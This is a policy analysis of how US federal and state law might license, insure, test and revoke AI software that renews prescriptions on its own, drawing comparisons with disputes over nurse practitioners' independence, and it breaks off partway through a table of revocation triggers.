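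The broad definition of control might discourage hospitals from keeping the power to switch off unsafe software, though. Nonalgorithmic observes that the draft does not rule out treating a hospital as a controller if it configures the system. A hospital that can switch off the software might also count as one, and could avoid that risk by giving up the power. The legislature could prevent this by protecting a hospital whose only control is the ability to stop the software, as long as the hospital stops it when it should.

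The draft treats clinicians who act on AI output differently. If the output was wrong, the law would presume that the clinician met the standard of care, as long as nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could overcome this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have noticed the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer from liability, including liability for how they chose, set up or monitored the system.

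The presumption is fair to a physician whose software displayed a false blood-test result with no sign of a problem. But it covers only clinicians who act on the AI's output. A physician who overruled the AI after careful thought and was wrong could rely only on the draft's general rule that using or not using AI is not in itself a breach. Since the jury experiments suggest that this physician already faces the greater legal risk, the draft could strengthen the incentive to agree with the software. A better version would give the same protection to clinicians who recorded their own reasonable judgement before seeing the AI's answer, whether or not they followed it.

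### Whether companies should have to carry insurance

The right to sue a company is worth little if the company has no money. Suppose a company issues a million renewals a year, and one in 100,000 seriously injures a patient through the company's fault. If each injury costs $1 million, the company owes $10 million a year, or $10 for every renewal. A large hospital system could probably pay, but a start-up might go bankrupt before most of the patients received anything.

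Doctronic's pilot already has malpractice insurance for the AI's decisions, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. But liability insurance generally pays only what the insured company legally owes. If a court enforced the $200 limit in Doctronic's terms, it would protect the insurer as well as the company. An insurance requirement therefore also needs a ban on disclaimers.

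The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would require AI providers to carry insurance equivalent to malpractice cover as a condition of their licence. They would also need a bond. The institute presents the bill's insurance and liability rules partly as a way to give investors certainty. Patients would benefit too, because the bill states that a provider–patient relationship exists when a patient relies on the service.

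The licence would belong to a company, so there would be a defendant with assets or insurance. An Iowa bill built on the same idea defined an AI provider as "a corporate or legal entity". Neither that bill nor a similar one in Idaho passed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). A serious weakness of the model bill is that if the state does not decide on an application within 90 days, the company automatically receives a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Insurance would then be one of the few checks before patients used the service.

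Insurers could be a useful check. They lose money when software injures people, so they have a reason to examine its error rate and charge more for a dangerous product. But they have few past claims to base prices on, and many patients will never discover that a bad renewal caused their illness, so premiums based on claims would miss those injuries. An insurer might also insist on physician review of every renewal, even where a regulator had good evidence that the software could work alone. A legislature should therefore require insurance in addition to an accuracy test.

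The amount of insurance also matters, because software can repeat one mistake many times. A policy that pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year might suit a single physician. If software renewed the same dangerous combination of drugs until 30 people were badly hurt, that policy would provide $100,000 for each person. The law should set the yearly limit based on how many patients use the service and require coverage that continues after the company closes, since some injuries take years to appear.

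### What the company can take over

A company can take over the duty to compensate patients, and may do so better than a physician who signed hundreds of renewals without reading them. The company designed the software, can correct a mistake for every patient at once, and can spread the cost of injuries across all its customers. A legislature could impose this duty without waiting for more accurate software by treating the company as a provider, banning disclaimers and requiring enough insurance.

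Error checking is harder to hand over. Software can reliably enforce fixed rules, such as a ban on renewing two drugs that should never be taken together. A second AI model might catch other mistakes, as Doctronic hopes, but it could miss the same ones as the first, just as the pathologists often failed on the same cases as their software. A physician who can speak to the patient or order a blood test may discover facts that neither program has. A regulator could test physicians and automated checks on the same invented unsafe requests. The invented patients would need to answer questions, or the test would miss mistakes that only a conversation could reveal.

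## What disputes over nurses' powers show about who should judge the evidence

Somebody has to run such a test and decide whether the results are good enough. Physicians know the most about prescribing but could lose work to the software, and the companies that know the most about the software are trying to sell it. American states have faced a similar problem for decades with nurse practitioners, who are registered nurses with graduate training in diagnosis and treatment. Medical associations have mostly opposed letting them work without a physician, nursing organisations have mostly supported it, and both sides cite studies.

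Nurse practitioners have been winning more independence from physicians. Becker's Physician Leadership's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (2026) counts 27 states, plus Washington, D.C., that let them diagnose and prescribe on their own authority. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the number at 30. The other states require an agreement with a physician or supervision by one, in some cases for the nurse's whole career.

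### The Columbia trial

Mary Mundinger, dean of nursing at Columbia University, led the best-known randomised trial comparing nurse practitioners with physicians, which the medical journal JAMA published in January 2000. *A Citation Analysis of the Top 50 Most Cited Nurse Practitioner Publications* ranks it second by citations in its field. Relias Media's *Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners* reports that the researchers enrolled 1,316 adults who had visited an emergency department or urgent care centre and had no regular doctor. They randomly assigned 806 to a clinic with seven nurse practitioners and 510 to clinics with 17 physicians. The nurses had the same authority and productivity requirements as the physicians.

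Six months later, the two groups reported similar health, and their test results for diabetes and asthma did not differ significantly. Among patients with high blood pressure, the lower (diastolic) reading averaged 82 mmHg with nurses and 85 with physicians. Patients rated physicians slightly higher on one of four measures of satisfaction. Both groups used about the same amount of health care over a year.

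Harold Sox, an internist who wrote the accompanying editorial, called the trial "a remarkable accomplishment". But Medical Economics reported that he found the claim that nurses' care was as good as physicians' "far from convincing". He argued that six months was too short and that the trial had not tested nurses on difficult diagnoses, emergencies or complex illness. California Healthline reported that the AMA objected to the "narrow population". About 90% of the patients were Hispanic, 77% were women, and their average age was 46.

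These criticisms were fair, but the critics' profession stood to lose from the result, and Mundinger had a stake too. Her own nurse-run practice in Manhattan was gaining seven new patients a week, according to Medical Economics. Random assignment protected the trial from some kinds of bias, but it could not stop her from overstating the results. She told the magazine that if nurses could do this well with poor patients who spoke little English, they could do a good job with any patients.

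### What the reviews found

*Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care* (Laurant, van der Biezen and colleagues, 2018) combined 18 randomised trials for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. Eight of the trials, with 36,529 patients, reported deaths. The death rate was 4.84 per 1,000 patients with nurses and 6.29 with doctors, but the confidence interval ran from 43% fewer deaths with nurses to 3% more, and the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low. Nurses probably controlled blood pressure slightly better and held longer consultations. The evidence was too uncertain to determine the effect on costs.

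In many of these trials, however, nurses could ask a doctor for advice, so the trials are weak evidence for removing the doctor. *Substitution of physicians by nurses in primary care*, an earlier meta-analysis, gives another reason for caution. Its overall results favoured nurses on hospital admissions and deaths, but the better-conducted trials tended to favour doctors, though not conclusively.

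Cochrane's *What are the effects of hospital care delivered by a nurse* (2026) extends the comparison to hospitals. Across 82 studies with 28,041 patients, replacing doctors with nurses probably made little or no difference to deaths. Some of the nurses worked under a doctor's supervision, and the reviewers had only moderate to little confidence in the evidence.

### A less favourable result from emergency departments

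In December 2016, the US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) allowed its nurse practitioners to work without physician supervision regardless of state law. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) studied 1.1 million visits to 44 VHA emergency departments over the next three years.

The departments tended to give nurses the healthier patients, so a direct comparison would have made nurses' results look too good. Chan and Chen used the staff rota to avoid this problem. Managers set rotas months ahead, so the number of nurses on duty on a given Tuesday did not depend on who fell ill that day. Patients who came on Tuesdays when more nurses were working were more likely to see one, but were otherwise much like patients who came on other Tuesdays. If they did worse on average, the likely reason was that more of them had seen a nurse.

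| Outcome | Nurses' patients | Physicians' patients | Estimated effect of seeing a nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the department | 120 minutes | 175 minutes | 11% longer |
| Cost of the visit | $813 | $978 | 7% higher |
| Preventable hospital stay within 30 days | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.25 percentage points higher |

Nurses look better on all three measures in the raw figures but worse after the adjustment. The increase in preventable hospital stays is about 20% of the average rate. The estimate for deaths was too imprecise to show which profession did better.

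On a measure based on medical spending, a randomly chosen nurse practitioner outperformed a randomly chosen physician in 38% of pairs. Within each profession, the gap between clinicians at the 25th and 75th percentiles was about three times the average gap between the two professions, so a licence is only a rough guide to how well its holder decides.

The AMA, which had criticized the Columbia trial, praised the new study's "sophisticated causal analysis" in *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*. This time the criticism came from nurses. The president of the Emergency Nurses Association said her members had concerns about the methodology, according to *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*.

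### Why the studies disagree

Emergency departments treat strokes, heart attacks and sepsis, which most of the earlier trials did not cover. Chan and Chen found that nurses added 12% to costs for the quarter of patients with the most other illnesses, compared with 7% for the quarter with the second fewest. They suggest that nurses and physicians may be closer to equal in primary care. They cite a study of VHA primary care which found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants may have done no worse than physicians, although most of them were supervised.

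Harder cases don't explain the rise in preventable hospital stays, though, because it appeared among the simpler patients. Among the most severe cases, nurses' patients had fewer such stays, perhaps because nurses admitted many more of them to hospital straight away. Restricting nurses to simple cases would therefore save money more reliably than it would prevent harm.

The Columbia trial could not have detected a difference this small. If 1.2% of physicians' patients had a preventable hospital stay and 1.45% of nurses' patients did, the nurses' group of 806 would have contained about 12 such patients instead of 10. A trial would need roughly 33,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap.

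Experience may also matter. The difference in time spent in the department was about half as large among clinicians who had treated roughly 100 more patients with the same diagnosis. The difference in preventable hospital stays did not shrink with experience, so practice seems to have made nurses faster without making their patients safer on this measure.

### Hours served or results shown

Many states have compromised by requiring new nurse practitioners to work with an experienced clinician for a set time before they can practise alone. The California Health Care Foundation's *Transition to Practice for California's Nurse Practitioners* (2021) lists the requirements, which ranged from 750 hours in Colorado to 6,240 in Arkansas. Another 15 states required no set period. The longest requirement was about eight times the shortest, so legislators probably did not base these figures on how long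 nurses take to become safe. The brief's author, herself a nurse practitioner, found no evidence that a required period had improved care, though she wanted more research.

A 2020 California law requires nurse practitioners to complete three years of full-time practice or 4,600 hours before they may work without physician oversight in certain settings, and three more years before they may do so anywhere else. An experienced clinician must confirm that the nurse has finished the first period. Under the original rules, the clinician had to practise in the same specialty and have no family or financial tie to the nurse, according to the California Academy of Family Physicians. Hooper Lundy reports that many nurse practitioners thought the state nursing board's regulations were obstructing the law. The legislature later relaxed them. Under the California Code (2024), the clinician need not share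 the nurse's specialty and is "not required to verify competence", so the signed form records only that the nurse has completed the required time.

This entry threshold is weak, but there is a practical reason for it. A nurse who saw two patients an hour would treat about 9,200 in 4,600 hours, far too few to measure a small difference in preventable hospital stays. A board that wanted evidence of each nurse's results would have to rely on more common and less serious mistakes, or on the judgement of a supervisor who had watched the nurse work.

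That excuse doesn't apply to software. A program holding 1,000 conversations at once would complete 4,600 hours of them in less than five hours, and a regulator would learn almost nothing from that total. However, the program could handle 33,000 supervised cases within weeks if enough patients and reviewers were available. Legislators who copied the nursing rules, or who counted patients as Doctronic's agreement does, would adopt a compromise that is necessary for nurses but not for software.

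### When competitors sit in judgement

Physicians who decide whether nurses may practise alone are also deciding whether to admit competitors. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal competition law, warned state legislators about this in a 2014 policy paper. They argued that limits on advanced practice nurses, who include nurse practitioners and nurse anaesthetists, could deprive patients of the benefits of competition even when legislators meant well. According to Healthcare Law Insights (2014), the paper relied heavily on an Institute of Medicine report, which found that restrictions varied widely between states for political reasons.

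West Virginia later considered putting some of these nurses under the state's medical or osteopathic board. FTC staff urged legislators to avoid any restriction that was not "narrowly tailored to address well-founded patient safety concerns". That test requires physicians to identify the danger and show that the restriction fits it. But the FTC's expertise is in markets, so it still needs clinicians to judge whether a danger is real.

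The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a blunter case in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). Dentists in North Carolina had begun whitening teeth, and other businesses then started offering the service for less. Dentists complained to the state dental board, where practising dentists held six of the eight seats. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering the cheaper providers to stop and warning of criminal liability, and those providers left the market (Midpage). The FTC accused the board of unlawfully restraining competition.

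State bodies can usually claim immunity from federal competition law. The Court held, with three justices dissenting, that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates has this immunity only if the state actively supervises it (central passage quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2015). Supervision means that an official who does not compete in that market reviews the substance of the board's decisions and can veto or change them.

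The court did not decide whether teeth whitening by non-dentists was safe, and it did not bar dentists from the board. Legislatures can still reserve work for a profession by statute, no matter how hard that profession lobbied for it. Utah's medical board was only giving advice when it asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. But if a state gave a board of practising physicians the power to ban AI prescribing, the board could face an antitrust lawsuit unless a disinterested official reviewed its decisions.

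### Training, cost and access

Physicians reply that they are defending patients and that nurse practitioners have less training. Critics of independent practice cited by the Cato Institute say that physicians complete 10,000 to 16,000 clinical hours in training, while nurse practitioners typically complete 500 to 720. Those figures exclude the years that many nurse practitioners had first worked as nurses. Still, the emergency department study partly supports the physicians. Nurse practitioners ordered more scans and sought more specialist advice than physicians did, which might mean they were less sure of their diagnoses. They also prescribed more antibiotics, yet more of their patients came back with infections.

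The physicians also complain that legislators respond more to cost and access than to evidence of safety, and the record gives them some support. The California Board of Registered Nursing's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2022) justifies the state's law partly by a shortage of primary care physicians, who made up only 32% of the physicians it counted, and by their uneven spread across the state. A federal rural health programme offers states money for committing to independent practice, and New Jersey and Tennessee have made that commitment, according to NCSBN (2026), which represents the state nursing boards. In March 2026, New Jersey's governor signed a law that frees qualified nurse practitioners from joint protocols with physicians, according to CM&F Group's *NP Full Practice Authority in 2026* (2026).

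Nurse anaesthetists can gain independence with even less evidence. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, normally requires a physician to supervise them in hospitals. A state's governor can opt out of this requirement without producing a study or an error rate, after consulting the medical and nursing boards and concluding that opting out is in the public's interest.

Better access can justify some risk, but savings are less certain. Chan and Chen estimated that sending a quarter of the VHA's emergency patients to nurse practitioners would cost an extra $129 million a year, even though the nurses earn half as much as physicians. If the nurses took only the simplest quarter of cases, the extra cost would be about one-fifth as large.

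Legislators can also mistake better access for better decisions. The California Health Care Foundation cites research linking independent practice by nurses to fewer emergency visits and readmissions. Such research compares states, or the same state before and after a change in the law, and its results may mainly reflect more people receiving care. If a state legalised AI prescribing, its health statistics might improve in the same way even if the software made worse decisions than physicians.

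### What carries over to software

The lesson applies only partly to AI. A nurse practitioner who harms patients can lose a licence, and the harm is limited to that nurse's own patients. Evidence about some nurses also applies to others, because they attend similar schools and pass the same examinations, whereas each software product needs its own trial. But that trial covers every copy of the version tested, so a regulator can learn more from it than from a trial of a few nurses.

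The financial interests are also larger with AI. Mundinger's practice might have gained some patients from a favourable result, whereas an AI company's entire revenue could depend on one. The company may also control the records that a critic would need to check its claims. Physicians have the opposite interest, because they earn money from the visits that software would replace. Officials may not be neutral either if their state receives federal money for loosening its rules, or if they negotiated the pilot they are judging.

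Anyone who knows enough to judge the evidence probably has some stake in the result, so the law should divide the work among different people. Physicians and the company could both comment on a trial's patients, outcomes and length before it began, which would make it harder for the losing side to object afterwards that the patient population was too narrow. Blinded clinicians could grade the decisions, and an official with no stake in either business would then decide whether the results met the standard.

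That official should also give the data to the physicians' associations and the company's rivals, and publish a response to the mistakes they find. Sox belonged to the profession that had the most to lose from the Columbia trial, but he was right about the trial's limits.

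## Whether federal clearance, state statute or both should grant authority

The FDA authorises medical products and the states license the people who prescribe, so software that prescribes on its own may need permission from both. Bills from 2025 and 2026 divide responsibility for granting that permission in very different ways, and most leave at least one part of the grant (the entry threshold, the scope limit or the revocation trigger) for someone else to write.

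### A federal bill that would require both

David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238) in the U.S. Congress in January 2025. The bill would extend the federal term "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug" to AI if a state statute authorises the AI to prescribe "the drug involved" and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the technology. Any of the three main routes to market would satisfy the FDA requirement, as would an emergency use authorisation, which the FDA can issue on weaker evidence during a declared emergency.

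The states would therefore set the limits of the software's authority. A state's permission for software to prescribe lisinopril for high blood pressure would not extend to the blood thinner apixaban.

The bill sets no maximum error rate of its own. It relies on whatever evidence the FDA demanded, and it does not expressly require that evidence to concern prescribing. Under a literal reading of the bill, a state could let software prescribe even if the FDA had cleared it only to suggest diagnoses to physicians. Other federal rules would probably require the company to return to the FDA before adding prescribing, but Congress could remove the doubt by requiring FDA authorisation for prescribing the drug in question.

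H.R. 238 has no revocation trigger either. Software would presumably stop counting as a practitioner if the state repealed its statute or the FDA withdrew its authorisation. But the bill would not require the state or the FDA to act, however many mistakes the software made.

ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) reports that House leaders referred H.R. 238 to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. In a MedPage Today story republished by Good Morning America, Schweikert said technology was starting to move "much faster than our regulatory rules". His 2023 bill with the same aim never left committee. The current bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

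### Utah's draft and the limits of human review

Utah's draft "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance", written for the 2027 legislative session, would let a company operate autonomous software without a permanent licence, but only under a temporary contract. It would also make companies liable for malpractice and sort clinical AI into three classes, which Nonalgorithmic describes. The last column of the table applies these classes to prescription renewals.

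| Class | What the system does | Needs a regulatory mitigation agreement? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision" | No | Drafts a renewal for a physician to approve |
| Directive | Carries out a clinical action before a provider reviews it, under an approved written protocol | Yes | Sends any renewal that satisfies the protocol |
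| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes "without meaningful review" | Yes | Decides alone whether to renew |

Meaningful review has the strict sense described earlier, in which a licensed provider judges each output before it takes effect. The draft adds a list of five practices that do not count:

- checking a sample of the outputs;
- looking at an output only once the patient has received it;
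- verifying nothing more than that the software worked or the paperwork was filled in;
- letting an output go ahead unless a clinician stops it;
- giving the reviewer too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge the one at hand.

Doctronic's second and third phases would fail this test, because physicians would review renewals only after they were issued, and eventually would review only a sample. The first phase could pass if the physicians have enough time and information. In the pilot's first five months, the first physician wanted more information before accepting about 9% of the renewals the software recommended. Under the draft, approving one of those renewals without that information would not count as meaningful review.

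These definitions are the draft's best feature, since they would stop a company from calling its software assistive just because a physician technically had the power to intervene. But the classes depend on how much a human reviews, regardless of how dangerous the decision is. A program that renews vitamin E on its own would need the same kind of agreement as one that renews blood thinners on its own, so each contract would have to set the scope limit.

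Each contract would also have to set the entry threshold. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the AI office reviews a proposal, then consults outsiders with clinical, technical and public health experience, including members of relevant boards. The company gives the office a demonstration version to attack. If the product uses generative AI, the company must also list the test cases from its own red teaming. This is a serious review, but the description doesn't include an error rate that the software must meet.

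Slides on a State of Utah public-notice page list "no framework for competency, scope, or oversight" among the problems with current regulation. They also list the lack of a clear boundary between pilots and deployment, and the lack of a definition separating autonomous from assistive AI. The draft would supply that definition.

The draft leaves that boundary uncertain too. The directive and autonomous classes could operate only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, which is temporary. A company whose software made almost no mistakes for two years would still have to stop when its agreement ran out, unless the state renewed it or the legislature created a permanent route. Legislators may reasonably want to see pilot results before creating one, but they could announce now which results would persuade them. That would make it harder to lower the standard later for a company whose results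 fell short.

The restriction to temporary agreements might apply to devices that clinics have used for years. IDx-DR gives a diagnosis that a primary care physician usually lacks the information to check, so it would seem to fall into the autonomous class despite its FDA authorisation. Unless the final bill exempts such devices, a Utah clinic could use IDx-DR only under a temporary agreement. Federal law overrides some state requirements on the safety and effectiveness of devices, so the manufacturer might challenge the restriction in court.

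Hospitals would have to record which version of each AI tool they run, including assistive tools, along with its class, the patients it serves, who may act on its output and when a clinician must review it. They would also have to name who is told of failures and who answers legal claims. These records would help an inspector find a tool that a hospital was using on the wrong patients. The state would enforce these duties through the hospital's licence, which a company selling renewals directly to the public may not have.

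### Iowa's attempt at a permanent licence

The Iowa General Assembly's *House Study Bill 766* (2026), which failed, would have created a permanent licensing system for companies whose software could "independently diagnose, treat, triage, or prescribe". Licensees could have prescribed anything within their approved scope except controlled substances. Dennis Tibben, a lobbyist for a group of independent physicians, objected that existing boards had rules that evolve with medicine, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026).

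FDA clearance would have been one way to qualify for a licence, but companies would not always have needed it. Class B licences would have covered software whose lawful use depended mainly on FDA authorisation, and a company with FDA clearance for the specific use would have been automatically eligible. Class A licences would have covered diagnostic or treatment services that did not rely on the FDA, and class C licences would have covered therapy, coaching and monitoring without diagnosis.

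The bill had a clearer entry threshold than H.R. 238 or the Utah draft. A new state board would have written benchmarks to ensure that software performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human health care provider" in the same or a similar specialty. Those benchmarks could have included false positive rates, false negative rates and results for subgroups of patients. However, courts use "reasonably prudent" to judge a person's conduct in a particular case. To turn the phrase into a number, the board would have had to find out how often prudent clinicians make mistakes.

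The voting rules would have made a strict error limit hard to adopt. The board had 11 seats, and any rule that materially restricted what AI companies could do, or created a material barrier to entry, needed two-thirds of its voting members. A strict error limit might well count as a barrier to entry, in which case it would have needed eight votes and four members could have blocked it. Ordinary decisions needed only a majority of those present, which could be four votes if six members attended. The board would also have had to find substantial evidence of a risk to patients and show that its rule was the least restrictive remedy.

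The Cicero Institute's model bill has a similar voting rule, which the institute argues keeps "professional turf wars" out of safety decisions. Physicians and AI companies both have money at stake, but the rule guards only against physicians' interests. A fairer rule would require the same majority to loosen a safety rule as to tighten one.

Iowa's scope limits had a broad exception. The board could have capped the number of patients, confined the software to certain conditions or required physicians to review its early decisions. None of these restrictions would have applied to a patient who gave informed consent and had a physician's referral or attestation on one of several grounds. The grounds included having a severe and life-threatening condition, having several chronic conditions, and living in an area short of health professionals. Another was having no timely access to a clinician,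 although a physician would have had to attest to it. Some of the patients most likely to be harmed by a mistake could therefore have used the software without the protections designed for its trial period.

Under Iowa's bill, "supervised" software could carry out a treatment plan while a licensed human "retains the ability to intervene". Utah's draft would not count that as meaningful review if the plan went ahead unless the human intervened. A company operating in both states could therefore truthfully call the same product supervised in Iowa and autonomous in Utah.

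The Iowa bill failed, but the same idea appears in the *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft model bill that a member legislator submitted to the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of state lawmakers. The draft would expressly apply the two-thirds rule to benchmarks as well as other restrictions. It becomes official ALEC policy only if the legislators on ALEC's board approve it.

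| Proposal | Entry threshold | Scope limit | What could end authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 238 | FDA authorisation, with no error rate in the bill | Drugs that a state statute allows | Loss of either state or FDA authorisation |
| Utah draft | Left to each agreement | Left to each agreement | End of the temporary agreement |
| Iowa bill | At least the performance of a reasonably prudent clinician | Licence terms and board restrictions, with wide exceptions | Discipline, or suspension if safety results worsen |

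### Paying for autonomous AI before permitting it

Senator Bill Cassidy, chair of the Senate's health committee, released a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act on 29 October 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that the draft calls for Medicare to test paying for AI that does clinical work by itself. Utah's draft would confine much of that AI to the state's sandbox.

A Medicare payment test would not by itself authorize software to prescribe in a state that reserves prescribing to humans. But payment could strongly influence what companies build and which permissions they seek. The test could also produce better evidence than a state pilot, because Medicare covers many older people with several illnesses and already receives the bills for their later hospital care. Congress could make payment conditional on a comparison group and published error rates, both of which Doctronic's agreement lacks.

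Iowa's bill shows how much a state programme can depend on federal money. It would have barred companies from claiming federal matching funds for AI services until the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid made clear that those services qualified. Until then, the state would have had to pay from its own or other non-federal funds.

### Whether a state can waive the federal prescription rule

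A state cannot waive a federal requirement. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that state sandboxes can temporarily waive or change state rules "but not federal ones". The Doctronic agreement does not try to waive federal law, and Iowa's bill would not have authorised anything that conflicted with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

A state has some control over how the federal rule applies, because state law largely determines who is "licensed by law" to prescribe. A state that licensed software to prescribe blood-pressure tablets could therefore argue that the software met the federal requirement. Utah's argument is weaker because its promise not to punish Doctronic for unlicensed prescribing does not give Doctronic a licence.

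Doctronic's renewals carry the name of a human prescriber. This is probably enough in the first phase, because a physician authorises each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In the second phase, the named physician would have made no decision about the patient. A court could then find that no practitioner had issued the prescription, and a pharmacist who filled it might have broken federal law. Utah should settle this question before allowing the second phase.

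H.R. 238 would remove much of the doubt, but perhaps not for Utah. Its first condition requires authority "pursuant to a statute of the State involved". Doctronic could argue that the statute behind the sandbox is enough. An opponent could reply that the statute only lets officials suspend penalties and does not authorise software to prescribe. The bill's official title is "to clarify" that AI can qualify as a practitioner, so its supporters may believe that existing law already allows this, though a court would not have to agree.

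### Whether a renewal agent is a medical device

Gerke also asked whether the software in Nolla Health's acne pilot is a medical device and, if so, whether it needs FDA review before sale and whether it received permission before the pilot began. She asked whether an AI tool may prescribe an acne treatment at all or whether only licensed human physicians may.

Federal law generally treats software as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016, Congress made an exception for some software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the basis of its recommendations for themselves. Doctronic's software might fit the exception while physicians approve every prescription renewal and can see the reasons for each recommendation. It would be much less likely to fit if it sent orders to pharmacies before a physician reviewed them, because no professional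 would be using its advice to make a decision.

Nolla's software has a weaker claim to the exception, even while physicians review its work, because it examines pictures of a patient's face to identify acne and the exception excludes software that analyses medical images. A court or the FDA would have to decide whether a scan taken on a patient's phone counts as a medical image, but the company is using the scan for a medical purpose.

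Supporters of state licensing say that autonomous AI is a service, not a product. Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* proposes that states license it as a "clinical practice" so that companies don't have to wait years for federal clearance. ALEC's draft and Iowa's bill compare such services to tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself, which have mostly reached patients without FDA review. The comparison has some force because Doctronic sells a patient a renewal, for $4 according to Dinsmore, rather than a copy of its program.

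A state can't change the federal definition of a device by calling the software something else. The patient also faces the same risk whether the company sells the program or only its decisions. If the FDA had concluded that a class A service in Iowa was an unauthorised device, the bill's clause on federal law would have left the company unprotected.

### What the FDA has done so far

Federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but by July 2026 the FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

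Seven months after Doctronic's launch, the FDA was still asking how to regulate generative AI in patient care. In August it published a discussion paper on the technology's "unique risks" and possible benefits and asked for comments (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*).

The FDA may see little reason to act while physicians approve every renewal. But its restraint gives companies much less certainty than an authorisation would. A new commissioner could take a different view, and a company in another state could not be sure of the same treatment. It also gives patients less protection, because the FDA does not have to examine the software's error rate before deciding not to intervene.

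Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects, as Utah's medical board does, that renewing a prescription is more than "an administrative exercise". If so, the FDA has good reason to examine software that renews prescriptions by itself.

### The case for a single federal standard

Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told hospitals to expect a "patchwork" of state rules over the next one to two years. Tanner reports that state legislators introduced more than 280 AI bills affecting health care in the first half of 2026. A hospital group with clinics in several states might have to switch off part of a program whenever a patient crossed a state line.

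One well-designed trial can test software for every state, because the same medical evidence applies in all of them. A blood-pressure tablet that is dangerous in pregnancy is dangerous in every state. The hypothetical trial described earlier, of renewal software with ten reasons to refuse a renewal, needed about 14,900 patients. If all 50 states required their own trial, the company would have to recruit 745,000. Small companies could not afford this, and patients would gain little from the repetition, although regulators would still need to check how the software performed in new places.

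A single federal standard could also be weak. From 28 December 2026, a federal rule will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how well it performs. Utah's draft would require hospitals to obtain that information before using a tool. If federal law barred states from adding such requirements, nobody would have to provide it.

It is unclear whether Congress will limit the states in this way. The Trump administration's legislative framework would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" while preserving the states' police powers, according to the law firm Baker Donelson. States have long used those powers to license professionals, but the framework does not specifically address medical AI. If a company argued that a state's ban on autonomous prescribing was an undue burden, the state could respond that the ban was ordinary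 professional licensing.

### The case for state experiments

Nobody yet knows which error rate, list of drugs or level of supervision works best, so a national rule written now might be wrong everywhere. Banta (2026) reported in *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* that Utah is letting companies test their products under tailored oversight while officials study what rules the state needs. If the pilot goes badly, the harm should be confined to people who used the service in Utah. Another state could try a shorter list of drugs or a longer period of physician review, and legislators could compare the results.

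Results from different states' pilots can be compared only if the states count the same things. Doctronic's renewals scored 91% or 97% depending on whether a second physician could overrule the first, so one state could report 91% and another 97%, both as "agreement". States that run pilots should adopt common definitions before patients enrol, even if they set different pass marks.

An experiment might also spread before anyone has learned from it. Iowa's bill would have required its board, with a few exceptions, to license companies that held an unrestricted authorisation for similar services in another state. One exception covered states whose rules were materially less protective than Iowa's, but the board would have had to show this for each state. A company could seek its first licence wherever the test was easiest and then use it to get licensed elsewhere. Recognising another state's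 evidence would be safer than recognising its licence, because each board could still apply its own threshold.

### The case for requiring both

H.R. 238 would give both the FDA and the states a role, which is sensible because each has knowledge the other lacks. The FDA has experience judging whether a product performs as its maker claims, and it can require one trial for the whole country. A state can decide which drugs and patients to entrust to software, investigate complaints and hold the company accountable to injured patients.

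Requiring both FDA authorisation and state approval, as the bill does, could still let software renew drugs for which it hasn't been properly tested. Suppose the FDA authorises renewal software after a trial in which almost everyone took tablets for blood pressure or cholesterol. A state legislature, reassured by the FDA's decision, then adds the blood thinner apixaban to the list of drugs that the software may renew. Both of the bill's conditions would arguably be met, although nobody had properly tested the software on people taking blood thinners. Congress could prevent this by requiring the FDA's authorisation to name the drugs or classes of drugs that the evidence covers, and by letting states shorten that list but not extend it.

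Requiring both permissions would also take longer, and some patients would go without medicine in the meantime. But a company could offer renewals before it had both if a physician meaningfully reviewed each one before it took effect, because the physician would then be the prescriber and no state would need to treat the software as one. Meanwhile, the company could collect evidence for the FDA, subject to the agency's rules on studying unauthorised devices, while state legislators decided which drugs to allow.

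## What should suspend or end an AI system's authority

Software that deserves permission to prescribe when approved may not deserve it a year later. The company may have updated the program, the patients it treats may have changed, or it may have a fault that no trial was large enough to reveal. A law must therefore specify what triggers revocation, who can act on each trigger, and how fast.

State medical boards have long experience suspending physicians, but software can repeat the same fault with every patient, and an update can change its decisions overnight. Suspending a renewal service also cuts off all its users at once, whereas colleagues can often take on a suspended physician's patients.

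### Six possible triggers

The table shows how a statute on prescription renewals might use each trigger.

| Trigger | Who could act | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| A serious injury that the software may have caused | The company, then the regulator | Pause and report within 24 hours |
| An error rate above a set level | The regulator, or the statute automatically | When the count reaches the limit, which may take months |
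| A change of model | The company, before release | Before the new version reaches patients |
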